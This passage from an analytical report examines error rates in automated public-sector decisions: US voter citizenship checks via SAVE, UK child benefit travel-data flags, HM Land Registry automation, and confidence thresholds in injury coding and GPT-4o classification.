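In this invented example, the first three weights add up to 30.6, so full agreement on name and birth date is about 1.7 billion times more likely if two records belong to the same person than if they belong to different people. But in a file of 300 million people, an average of 0.15 strangers would agree with a given voter on all three fields by chance. If the voter has one record in the file, the odds that a matching record is hers are only about 5.5 to 1, a probability of 85%. If the last four digits of her Social Security number also agree, the odds rise to about 54,000 to 1.

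Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, a program run by Kansas to find people registered in two states, used the weaker kind of match. It gave participating states lists of registrations that shared a first name, last name and date of birth. With common names, some matches are bound to be coincidences. Among 1,000 men named John Smith whose births are spread evenly over 60 years, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 21,900 possible birth dates, so on average about 23 pairs would share a birth date by chance.

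Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election, and perhaps fewer, because the records of who voted contain errors. They also used partial Social Security numbers to assess a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. They found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. Such a rule affects strangers who share a name and birth date, and people who are registered in two states but vote only once, from the older address.

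Better identifiers would have removed many of Crosscheck's false matches, but they would not have corrected outdated records. Suppose a student from India gets a Social Security number in 2009 and becomes an American citizen in 2019. Her name, birth date and number match the federal record, which still lists her as a foreign student. If one in five such entries is out of date, conclusions drawn from them are right about 80% of the time, and raising the certainty of the match from 99% to 99.99% barely changes that.

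### How SAVE checks a voter

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) service that Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Users generally had to search for one person at a time using a DHS number, such as an alien registration number, according to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). SAVE ordinarily could not verify people born in the United States, because DHS had no immigration records on them.

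In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials access to citizenship data. By late May, DHS had linked SAVE to Social Security Administration (SSA) records, allowed searches by full or partial Social Security number, and let states upload their entire voter rolls. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained a recording in which a senior official at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, said his team had tested and deployed the tool in two weeks.

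According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) and the district court opinion reprinted in it, a state then uploads names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. SSA compares each line with its master file and returns separate true-or-false results for the number, name and birth date, along with a citizenship code. "A" stands for a US citizen and other letters stand for categories such as foreign students, but the code can be blank.

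If SSA's records confirm that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If they do not, but the state or SSA can supply a DHS number, SAVE uses it to search 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews the case by hand if none of those systems confirms citizenship. If no DHS number is available, the automated search ends and the state receives a request for more information. Under DHS's standard agreement, the state must then ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

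Naturalised citizens are especially exposed to error because many got their Social Security numbers while still foreign nationals. They have no duty to report their change of citizenship to SSA until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. SSA had cautioned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but might not be current if others used it later. DHS also acknowledged in internal documents that the data could produce "incomplete or false results". One naturalised voter in Virginia tried unsuccessfully to correct their SSA record before the November 2025 elections.

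DHS often had the correct citizenship status in its own files. A USCIS employee told Missouri officials that some of the most accurate citizenship records could not be searched without a DHS number, which staff could not always find. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, this is a missed link, a failure to connect two records that belong to the same person, and it leaves the outdated SSA entry as the only evidence. When Missouri asked why SAVE had classed a voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 but later as a citizen, it was told that DHS had added passport data in the meantime.

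### State and county results

Officials have followed up on some of the flags. In the table, the Texas total comes from Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the Travis County figures from The Washington Times (2026), the Maricopa County figures from KJZZ's *Mayes* (2026), and the other figures from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

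| Place | Flagged voters | Later cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | about 545 | about 20% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona (only those who had voted) | 60 | 52 | 87% |

The shares are hard to compare because officials checked in different ways. Missouri shortened its lists after DHS corrected its data, and the people still on them may still be citizens. In Maricopa County, the recorder flagged 207 people. The county attorney investigated the 60 who had cast ballots and found eight noncitizens. The other 147 could have a different error rate.

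Travis County's own figures have changed considerably. In December 2025 the county learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The groups that sued DHS put the share at 25%, which Texas did not dispute. The county later gave the figure of 65 in a filing with DHS. That figure may include people who had registered to vote through the department, which requires proof of citizenship. The Texas Tribune reported that hundreds of the Texans on the list had registered this way.

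Denton County's results better show how uncertain SAVE's accuracy is. Twelve of the county's 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their forms that they were not, but election staff had registered them anyway. The remaining 58 cases had no clear answer, so between 17% and 86% of the flags were correct. The county removed voters who did not answer in time, although the elections administrator suspected that most people on the list were citizens.

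SAVE has also found people who should not have been on the rolls. Officials in Polk County, Florida, removed 69 flagged voters after confirming that they were noncitizens (Putterman, 2026, *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*). The county could not say how many people SAVE had flagged in total, so the error rate there cannot be calculated.

Utah reached its result by adding several checks. According to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, driving-licence data left the citizenship of 71,314 of the state's 2 million voters unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a staff review of the files reduced it to 486. By January 2026, officials had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. SAVE was useful here mainly for clearing people. When it could not confirm someone's citizenship, staff reviewed the file before the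 state wrote to the voter.

### Base rates

Noncitizens are rare on voter rolls, and that rarity limits what any screening tool can achieve. The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the condition an agency is looking for. Write it as $b$, the share of noncitizens that a tool detects as $d$, and the share of citizens that it wrongly flags as $f$. The positive predictive value is then

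$$\text{PPV} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If a voter roll of one million registrants includes 100 noncitizens, a tool that detects 95% of noncitizens and wrongly flags only 0.1% of citizens would flag 95 noncitizens and about 1,000 citizens. Only 8.7% of its flags would be correct, even though it would classify 99.9% of all registrants correctly.

SAVE's real false-flag rate is lower than 0.1%. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that the expanded system had verified more than 65 million voters as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about 4.4 flags per 10,000 voters. Even if every flagged person were a citizen, the false-flag rate would be under 0.05%. The share of flags that are correct still depends heavily on the unknown share of noncitizens among the voters checked. If 1 in 10,000 were noncitizens and SAVE detected 95% of them,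 it would have found about 6,200, and 22% of its flags would be correct. If 4 in 10,000 were noncitizens, 86% of its flags would be correct.

In Texas, the roughly 545 flagged voters who turned out to be citizens are only 0.003% of the state's 18 million registered voters, but they are a fifth of the people on the list. An official deciding whether to cancel a flagged registration needs the second figure, which is a minimum because some citizens may never have answered their letters.

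### The accuracy rate that DHS lowered

In May 2026 The Washington Times reported that DHS had cut SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%. Measured accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. USCIS told Congress that cases had become more complex and that many experienced employees had left, but it did not tell the newspaper why it had lowered the target. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which favours the checks, considered 98% pretty good for a government program.

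The 98% measures only how often employees reached the right answer when they checked a case manually. It leaves out searches that ended early because nobody had a DHS number. Some critics wrongly apply the remaining 2% to every query. Two per cent of 65 million voters would be 1.3 million people, about 45 times as many as SAVE flagged.

Even the manual checks could be 98% accurate and still produce many wrong findings of noncitizenship. Suppose analysts examine 10,000 people, of whom 300 are noncitizens, and make 200 mistakes, all of them about citizens. They would be right in 98% of cases, but 200 of the 500 people they classed as noncitizens, or 40%, would be citizens. The errors The Washington Times describes also involve citizens classed as noncitizens, often people born abroad to American parents, or children who became citizens automatically through a parent and never updated their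 records.

### Who decides that a voter is ineligible

Federal officials say that SAVE does not itself disqualify anyone. Brian Broderick, who leads the verification division of USCIS, acknowledged that the system cannot always find current information on people born abroad, and said that states decide what to do when it cannot verify someone. The Department of Justice went further, telling the Supreme Court that SAVE never definitively identifies a person as a noncitizen. That is hard to reconcile with the district court's finding that SAVE responses can include "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that only noncitizens have. Texas also told one naturalised voter that SAVE records showed the voter was not a citizen.

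Texas passed the list to its counties without reviewing it. A spokesperson for Jane Nelson, then the secretary of state, said the office was not an investigative agency. The office compared the 2,724 names with public safety records only later. Under Texas law, counties write to flagged voters, who have 30 days to prove their citizenship before they lose their registration (KERA News, 2025). The voter bears the burden of proof, as benefit recipients did under Robodebt. A removed voter can get the registration back immediately by presenting proof, even at a polling place, so a mistaken removal is easier to correct than a mistaken debt that an agency has already collected.

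In April 2026 Nelson wrote to USCIS about the problem. She asked the agency to make sure it was using the most accurate data and to tell Texas if it could confirm that anyone on the list was a citizen. Her letter also mentioned errors in the state's own licence records and still described SAVE as critically important. By July her office had received no answer.

Missouri officials told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while the flags were still under review. When reporters asked whether this was a problem, the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, called it a "good point". In Boone County, one flagged voter had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from the county clerk's staff, whose initials were on the form, so the county's paper file held better evidence of his citizenship than the federal database did.

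Arizona's rules distinguish between flagging a voter as a possible non-citizen and confirming that the voter is one. The state's election manual tells a county recorder to cancel a registration after confirming that the person is not a citizen. The Maricopa County recorder had moved flagged voters to a "not eligible" category, and in October 2026 the state attorney general's office argued that suspicion alone did not meet the manual's standard. Two weeks before the election, the recorder still had not restored 24 of the 52 voters whom the county attorney had cleared. Better record matching would not have helped these 24 voters, because their citizenship was no longer in doubt.

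### The court rulings and the 2026 election

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued over the expanded system in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington set the system aside. She held that DHS lacked statutory authority for it, that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had adopted it arbitrarily. On that view, every search was unlawful, including those that correctly identified noncitizens.

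The government relies mainly on a 1996 statute that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship and overrides certain limits on sharing that information. It also argues that the groups have no right to sue, because any harm to voters comes from the states. The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September to suspend the ruling, with one of three judges dissenting. It reasoned that states use SAVE because they expect the results to inform their decisions, so their reaction to an adverse result is predictable. Meanwhile, a federal court in Florida had ordered DHS to restore parts of the system for four states under an earlier settlement.

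On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed DHS to use the expanded system again while the appeal continues. The majority reasoned that the district court's order prevented inquiries about individual voters, which federal law permits even shortly before an election. Federal law forbids "systematic" removals in the 90 days before an election, and the justices are due to hear a case on the scope of that ban in December, according to The National Memo's *False Alarm! Trump's DHS Minions Find Nearly Zero Noncitizen Illegal Voters* (2026). Justice Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the risk to recently naturalised voters. The lower courts have not yet decided whether the system is lawful.

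By late October, what happened to flagged voters depended on their state. WFAE's *NC sends letters to nearly 1,400 voters flagged as potential noncitizens* (2026) reported that North Carolina wrote to 1,392 people, about 0.02% of its registered voters, and promised not to remove anyone automatically. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) warned that the letters, which went out just before early voting, might still deter citizens from voting. In Utah, a further audit had left more than 5,000 voters unverified, and the state sent ballots limited to federal races to over 4,000 people who had not replied. Many of the unverified voters were older people who had registered when the state required no documents.

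The Justice Department also demanded that California set aside ballots from 20,930 suspected noncitizens on a separate list. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles could not match 8,880 of the names, or 42%, to the state's current voter file, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). A failed match may mean that the person is not registered or that the two files spell the name differently, but it does not establish that the person is a citizen. The researchers also found at least 22 people on the list who appeared to be citizens. On 30 October a federal appeals court refused to order California to set the ballots aside.

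### Missing return journeys and UK child benefit

HMRC made the mistake of inferring from missing travel records that claimants had emigrated. Child benefit is for people who live in the UK and are responsible for a child, and a parent can normally keep it while abroad for up to eight weeks. HMRC searched Home Office travel data for parents with an outward journey and no recorded return. It then stopped their payments and asked them to show that they still lived in the UK.

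A return can be missing for many other reasons. Polish Express, a Polish-language news site, relays two cases from The Guardian. In one, a family never took its flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. In the other, a parent had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the data did not show that she had come back. A family that flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin may leave no record of its return, because there are no routine passport checks at the Irish land border. In all these cases, HMRC could have been completely certain that it had matched the travel record to the right parent.

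The government credited a pilot with ending about 2,600 claims and saving £17 million, and it expected the full programme to save £350 million over five years. In the pilot, HMRC also searched payroll tax records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK. When it expanded the programme in 2025, it dropped that check to streamline the process.

An invented example illustrates how much the payroll check could matter. Suppose 100,000 claimants travel abroad, 300 of them emigrate, and the data lacks a return journey for 1% of the others. HMRC would flag the 300 emigrants and 997 residents, so 23% of its flags would be correct. If payroll records cleared 70% of the flagged residents and none of the emigrants, 299 residents would remain and about half of the flags would be correct. Payroll records would not clear a parent who is self-employed or not working.

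The reported outcome was worse than either figure. Polish Express, again citing The Guardian, reports that HMRC wrongly stopped payments to 17,048 of 23,794 parents, or 72%. Just over 1,100 were ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases were unresolved. These numbers are second-hand and provisional, but even if every parent in the unresolved cases had emigrated, only 28% of the flags would have been correct. Among resolved cases, about 6% were correct.

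HMRC apologised to parents whose payments it had wrongly stopped, but at first said it was confident that most of the suspensions were accurate. It restored the payroll check and began giving parents a month to reply before stopping their payments. Parents with no payroll record still depend on the letter reaching them and on finding documents that prove they came home.

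## Automated entries in the land register of England and Wales

HM Land Registry keeps the land register of England and Wales, which has more than 27 million titles, and now uses software to decide some applications to change it. A mistaken entry in the register can change who owns a house, whereas a voter is still a citizen when federal records wrongly list her as a foreign student, and a Robodebt notice could not make anyone owe money.

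### How a mistaken entry changes ownership

Suppose a fraudster poses as the owner of an empty house and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. A forged deed normally transfers nothing. But under the Land Registration Act 2002, once the Registry enters the buyer as proprietor, the mistaken entry itself makes the buyer the legal owner until someone alters the register.

The original owner can ask the Registry or a court to correct the mistake. The Act limits corrections that would harm a registered owner's title, and calls these corrections rectification. If the buyer has moved in, the register generally stays as it is unless the buyer consents or helped cause the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust for the buyer to keep the house.

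The state pays an indemnity to whichever innocent party loses. Claimants receive less if their own carelessness contributed to the loss, and nothing if it was the whole cause. An original owner who does not get the house back can claim at most its value when the Registry made the mistake, plus interest and costs. After a long rise in prices, that may not be enough to buy a similar house.

The same law makes the register unusually reliable for software to consult, because the register itself determines who legally owns a house. The citizenship codes that SAVE used, by contrast, could be wrong because they were out of date. The harder task is checking the new facts in an application, such as whether the owner really signed the deed.

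### What the software decides

By September 2025, HM Land Registry had fully automated several simple types of application, such as removing a deceased owner's name, according to its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025). In the previous financial year it had also automated 30,000 additional charge applications (a charge is a lender's right over a property, usually a mortgage), less than 1% of the 4.4 million applications to change the register that year.

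The Registry has since automated applications to sever a joint tenancy (HM Land Registry, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). Co-owners sever a joint tenancy so that each one's share passes under their will instead of going automatically to the survivor. HM Land Registry (2026) promised in its business plan to automate residential mortgage applications during 2026/27.

HM Land Registry (2022) named four conditions for automating an application. The application must arrive in digital form, the Registry must be able to trust its contents, software must be able to process it, and the register must be machine-readable. Nearly 60% of the Registry's data was machine-readable at the time.

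Each application must also pass the Registry's "business rules", which cover matters that caseworkers currently check. Software makes some of these checks before the conveyancer (the lawyer handling the transaction) submits the application, and others after it arrives. It can compare the application with both the register and the wording of the transfer or mortgage deed. The Registry also considered checking entries after registration but had not yet settled the details, according to HM Land Registry's *Testing our approach to faster, sustainable services* (2023).

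For a new mortgage, such rules might require a valid title number, a borrower whose name matches the registered owner's, and no entry that forbids the mortgage without someone else's consent. An application with a forged signature could meet all three conditions. The Registry describes pass-or-fail rules, with no confidence score to calibrate or threshold to test.

The Registry wants a regulated lawyer's assurance for facts that software cannot check. It tested this with four large firms, mainly on new charges. The lawyer must reasonably believe that every application is true and accurate, but may reach that belief by checking only a sample of the firm's work. An automated entry could therefore go through even if neither a Registry official nor the lawyer who vouched for it has looked at the application.

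HM Land Registry has published little about how many register changes software now decides. The share was 29% in October 2022, according to the Registry's *making our services more efficient* (2022). That year it predicted that the share would reach up to 70% by March 2025, as reported in Legal Futures' *Up to 70% of land register updates to be automated by 2025*. The Registry's review of performance in 2025-26 does not state whether the share reached that level. The review's 90% automation figure covers requests for information, such as official copies of a title, which do not change anyone's rights.

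### Extracting local land charges

The Registry uses a language model in a separate project, the Local Land Charges Register. Local land charges are obligations and restrictions that affect a property, such as planning conditions and tree preservation orders. The Registry is bringing together more than 25 million records of these charges, many of them on paper, from 331 local authorities.

HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes a tool that uses text-recognition software to turn scanned pages into text, and a large language model and several purpose-built models to help identify the charges and put them in a standard format. Controls are meant to keep out invented information and stray text such as menus. One person runs the data through the tool, and a quality team then cross-checks the output.

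The London borough of Newham was the first authority whose written records went through the tool and passed all the quality checks. The Registry had estimated that the work would take 20 people three months, but four people finished it in four weeks. If everyone worked full time, that is 16 staff-weeks instead of about 260. The Registry measured this saving against its own estimate, not against a team doing the same work by hand.

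Every batch of Newham's data passed the quality assessments the first time. The Registry calls the tool more accurate than manual work but gives no error rate for either. It also does not say how many errors a batch may contain and still pass, or whether the tool uses a confidence threshold to send doubtful records to staff. A batch of 100,000 charges that was 99.9% accurate would contain 100 wrong ones. The Registry has since used the tool for two more councils. It was still looking for ways to handle handwriting and poor scans.

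An extraction error here has a milder legal effect than a mistake about title. Under the Local Land Charges Act 1975, a tree preservation order still binds the land even if it is missing from the register, and a buyer who relied on an official search can claim compensation. Errors may have more serious effects as the Registry applies similar methods to title. In 2026/27 it plans to convert old handwritten deeds into structured data for its caseworkers, and a misread deed could lead to an entry that changes someone's ownership.

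### Error figures and indemnity payments

The Registry's main published measure of accuracy is the yearly improvement in new register entries. The Registry reported an improvement of 11.7% in 2025-26, against a target of 5%. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reported an improvement of only 2% in the measure's first year.

The measure reflects both the frequency and the impact of errors, and the Registry's performance review does not give the underlying error rate. Even if the measure counted only frequency, a fall from 100 errors per 1,000 entries to 88 and a fall from 10 to 8.8 would both appear as a 12% reduction. The figure also covers all new entries together, so it cannot show whether software makes more mistakes than staff.

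Indemnity payments give a better idea of the harm. In 2025-26 the Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. (The annual report's financial review instead gives £1.6 million allocated against 948 claims.) Five causes account for almost all the money.

| Cause of claim | Claims | Paid, including costs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £932,886 | 38% |
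| Errors in or omissions from register entries | 80 | £909,628 | 37% |
| Extent of registered titles | 77 | £361,395 | 15% |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 252 | £120,234 | 5% |
| Errors in filed extracts | 341 | £83,411 | 3% |

The average fraud claim cost the Registry about £187,000, while the average claim over a filed extract cost £245. The largest single payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer of a whole property. A system could therefore reduce the number of errors considerably and still increase losses if it let through a few more forgeries.

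The Registry's error rate cannot be found by dividing the 775 claims by the year's 4.6 million applications, which gives about one in 6,000. Three-quarters of the claims concerned filed extracts, lost documents or administrative errors. Some owners discover a mistake only when they try to sell, years later, and others never do. When the Registry corrects a mistake before anyone loses money, there may be no claim. The published breakdown also does not separate mistakes by software from mistakes by staff.

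### Thirteen complaints under legal review

In 2024 the Registry's board commissioned a review of how the organisation treats its customers. For this review, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland examined 13 past complaint files and assessed, among other things, whether the Registry's legal decision had been correct. The firm had also taken part in the pilot of lawyers' assurances, but these files concerned casework by staff. According to HM Land Registry's *Customer Care Review Committee Final Report* (2025), the firm found six decisions correct, three partly correct and three incorrect, and the remaining file contained no identifiable complaint.

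The lawyers reached these findings by compiling a detailed chronology of each case from the Registry's records. They asked for missing documents, some of which the Registry could not find. The cases had lasted 7.8 years on average, and three were so old that the firm had to digitise paper files.

One of the incorrect decisions concerned a boundary that the Registry had drawn through a customer's porch, putting half of it on the neighbour's land. Boundaries on the register are normally only approximate, so a small discrepancy need not be a mistake. The courts have refused to set a fixed tolerance. They consider, for example, how large the disputed area is compared with the rest of the property, and whether it is physically distinct and particularly important to the owner. A program can measure the area, but it has no fixed threshold for deciding whether the discrepancy is a mistake.

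In the other two incorrect decisions, the Registry had maintained that a registrar's decision could not be changed. The lawyers found nothing in the Act to support this. The partly correct decisions involved a neighbour whom staff had not told about an application, a charge they had registered incorrectly, and an overly narrow reading of restrictive covenants, which limit how owners may use their land. Together, the six cases included errors of fact, law and procedure.

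The complaints about the three incorrect decisions lasted nine, 20 and 24 years, although the lawyers described the decisions as minor discrepancies that the Registry could easily put right. In another file, the Registry had registered some of a customer's land to a neighbour. The customer came home from work to find that the neighbour had removed eight metres of fence and put up a new one along the new boundary.

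Six of the 13 decisions, or 46%, were at least partly wrong, but this is not the Registry's error rate. The files came from disputes, the review committee had recommended four of them, and 13 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A reliable estimate would require a random sample of finished registrations, including those nobody had complained about. The lawyers suggested either a further small review devoted to legal decisions or a second opinion on every legal decision in a complaint file.

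### Is registration formulaic?

HM Land Registry's *Fast : Efficient : Resilient* (2023) argues that most registration decisions are "routine – formulaic" once the facts are right. Conveyancers already work hard to establish those facts before a sale, so the Registry sees little reason to check them all again. It cites New Zealand, where software immediately processes 87% of the cases that staff used to handle. That figure does not show how many of the entries are correct.

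The complaint files partly support the Registry. In one case, staff dealt with a claim of adverse possession (ownership through long occupation) without noticing that the land was already registered. Software that compares every application with the register should catch such an oversight more reliably than a busy caseworker. It could also hold each application until the neighbours have received notice.

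But the facts in applications are often wrong or incomplete. The Registry typically sends around 800,000 requests a year about errors or omissions that applicants could have avoided. Each request defers the application until the applicant replies. The Registry has added digital checks and published each firm's record, and it sent about 108,000 fewer requests last year. Applications may have improved, but the number would also fall if the Registry checked less.

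Fraud is harder to deal with because a competent forger's application has no errors or omissions. In one recent case, a report to the Registry's fraud line about several addresses led investigators to a group of apparently linked people and companies, some using aliases, whose activities affected 29 applications. The Registry cancelled the fraudulent applications, and the main offender received a ten-year prison sentence. Rules that check each application separately could have missed the connection.

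Since August 2025 the Registry has been ready to accept qualified electronic signatures, which require a provider to verify the signer's identity first, for example through facial recognition. This makes impersonation harder, but it does not establish that the owner understood the deed or signed it freely.

Owners can also sign up for Property Alert, a free service that notifies them when someone applies to change their property's records. The alert gives them a chance to object while the application waits for a decision. If software registers a forged mortgage or transfer within seconds, the owner will receive the alert after the entry has taken legal effect, unless the Registry builds in a delay.

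## Confidence thresholds that decide which cases a person reviews

HM Land Registry's business rules sort applications into those that pass every check and those that fail at least one. With a confidence score, an agency can instead rank all its cases and choose how many to decide automatically. The right cases reach a person only if the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones and the agency sets the threshold sensibly.

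### Error against coverage

Computer scientists call this method selective classification. An analyst takes cases with known answers, sorts them from the highest confidence to the lowest, and works out two figures for every possible threshold $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(C \ge t), \qquad \text{error}(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid C \ge t)$$

Plotting error against coverage gives a curve. At full coverage, the error is the system's error rate across all cases. If the score is informative, the error falls as the agency raises the threshold and automates less. In the earlier example of 1,000 determinations, the system was wrong in 13% of all cases and in 10% of the 800 with a confidence of 0.95. Sending the other 200 to officials would lower the error rate of the automatic decisions by only three percentage points.

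Calibration alone does not determine how accuracy changes with the share of cases automated. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, a classifier is right half the time. If its calibrated scores are 0.6 for half the cases and 0.4 for the rest, automating the higher-scoring half gets 60% of those cases right. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, it gets 80% right.

Calibration lets an agency derive its threshold from costs. Suppose a review costs 20 euros and always finds the right answer, while a wrong automatic decision costs 1,000 euros. Automating a case with confidence $p$ then costs $(1-p) \times 1{,}000$ euros on average, which is less than the cost of a review when $p$ is above 0.98. This calculation treats all costs alike, even though the agency saves the 20 euros and the claimant may bear most of the 1,000.

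### Injury codes at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a confidence threshold since 2014 in its annual survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in a few sentences, and the Bureau converts the description into codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the body part, the event, the object that caused the harm, and any secondary object. For example, a report about a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor and broke an arm is coded as janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor. A program assigns a code when its confidence exceeds the threshold, and staff assign the rest.

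These codes are used to produce statistics and don't determine anyone's rights, so the Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory* lists the program as not "high impact". But the Bureau tested its staff and its software against the same reference labels, so the results can show what a threshold achieves.

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the Bureau obtained the labels. The Bureau gave each of 1,000 cases to three experts in different regions, who coded it without seeing the original codes or consulting one another. Pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time, and national staff settled the disagreements. Even careful coders can disagree, because a job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes.

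The Bureau's ordinary manual process, even after several rounds of review, had produced an occupation code that matched the settled answer in 68.3% of cases, compared with 78.6% for a new neural network. For the event that caused the injury, the manual process was right in 52.4% of cases and the network in 69.8%.

Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how the Bureau set its threshold. For each value between 0 and 100%, analysts combined the program's codes for cases above the threshold with the human codes for cases below it, then compared the combined set with the expert labels. They looked for the value that gave the best overall quality. That value depends on how accurate the staff are. If they are often wrong, the program can be left to code cases that it is also quite likely to get wrong.

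In 2019 the program assigned 90% of occupation codes. If it was as accurate as the network in the 2017 test, it would have coded at most 786 cases in 1,000 correctly. By this rough calculation, at least 114 of the 900 it coded automatically would have been wrong, or about 13%. That is well below the 32% error rate of the manual process, but it would be a poor error rate for benefit refusals that no official had seen.

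The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded automation slowly. At first it used the software only for review, according to Oh (2024) in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*. The Bureau's latest coverage figures, in *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, are for the 2023 survey.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
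| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

Coverage fell in 2020 because staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, whatever its score. This was sensible because a program trained on earlier injuries could have assigned wrong codes with high confidence to cases of a disease it had no examples of. The second fall probably has a similar cause. In 2023 the Bureau adopted a new injury classification, and coverage dropped for all five injury codes but rose for occupation, which belongs to a separate classification. Measure also recommended holding back a sample of cases to keep checking the program, because a threshold that suits one year's cases may not suit the next year's.

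### One language model in eight setups

The Bureau trained its program for a single task. A public body can now get a classifier much faster by prompting a general language model, and may then apply a review rule to the output. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much such a rule depends on the details of the setup.

The study used 1,200 questions that members of the UK parliament asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics, and their codes served as the reference labels. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, classified the questions under eight configurations. The default prompt described every topic, gave a coding rule and six worked examples, and asked only for the label. The alternatives left out the examples, or both the examples and the rule; named the historical period or the speaker's party; allowed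 a free-text answer; or had the model write out its reasoning first. The most explicit of the reasoning prompts, chain-of-thought, asked for step-by-step reasoning before the label.

Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, with the default at 69.6%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the configurations disagreed on 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions for which every label survived.

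| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions |
|---|---|
| All the same, matching the human label | 717 |
| All the same, differing from the human label | 191 |
| Mixed, some matching the human label | 215 |
| Mixed, none matching the human label | 76 |

Some of this variation occurs even when the setup stays the same. Yorke ran the default configuration five times with the temperature, the setting that normally controls randomness, at zero, and 65 questions still received more than one label. On average, any two of these runs differed on 2.78% of labels, while each alternative configuration differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. The repeat runs took place about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI could have changed the model in between, so a change in the model may explain some of the gap.

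Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when several classifiers perform about equally well overall but give conflicting answers in individual cases. Averages can hide these conflicts, as in Yorke's data, where the same five topics were the most common under every configuration. But a claimant has only one case, and if a benefit agency classified households this way, the outcome could depend on whether a contractor had put examples in the prompt. The statute would provide no basis for choosing between the two prompts.

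Yorke then applied a hypothetical review rule that flagged any output with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. The approximate counts are derived from the percentages Yorke reports.

| | Default | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,200 outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 432 | 11 |
| Passed without review | 768 | 1,189 |
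| Passed, but differing from the human label | 126 | 372 |
| Flagged, and differing from the human label | 239 | 6 |

A reviewer would have seen about two-thirds of the outputs that differed from the human label under the default setup, but fewer than 2% with chain-of-thought. Even under the default setup, 126 of the 768 unreviewed outputs differed from the human label. If a score of 0.99 meant a 99% chance of being right, at most eight should have differed.

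The way Yorke obtained the score limits what the comparison can prove. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token. Yorke's procedure selected one position in the output and took the highest probability that any valid topic code had there. If the model answers with only a code, that position is probably the answer. If it reasons first, the position may come before the final answer, so the score may belong to a different code from the one the model gave. Even at the right position, a score after several sentences of reasoning might mainly measure how well the code follows from those sentences, which could be mistaken. The experiment shows that an agency could change its prompt, keep its threshold, and lose almost all its human review with no noticeable change in accuracy, but it does not show that reasoning makes language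 models more confident in general.

A label that differs from the human one is also not always wrong. In one question, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the configurations filed it under law and crime, while three configurations chose social welfare. Yorke also sampled rare topics much more often than they occur in parliament, so accuracy on the ordinary mix of questions could differ.

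### When disputed cases disappear from the figures

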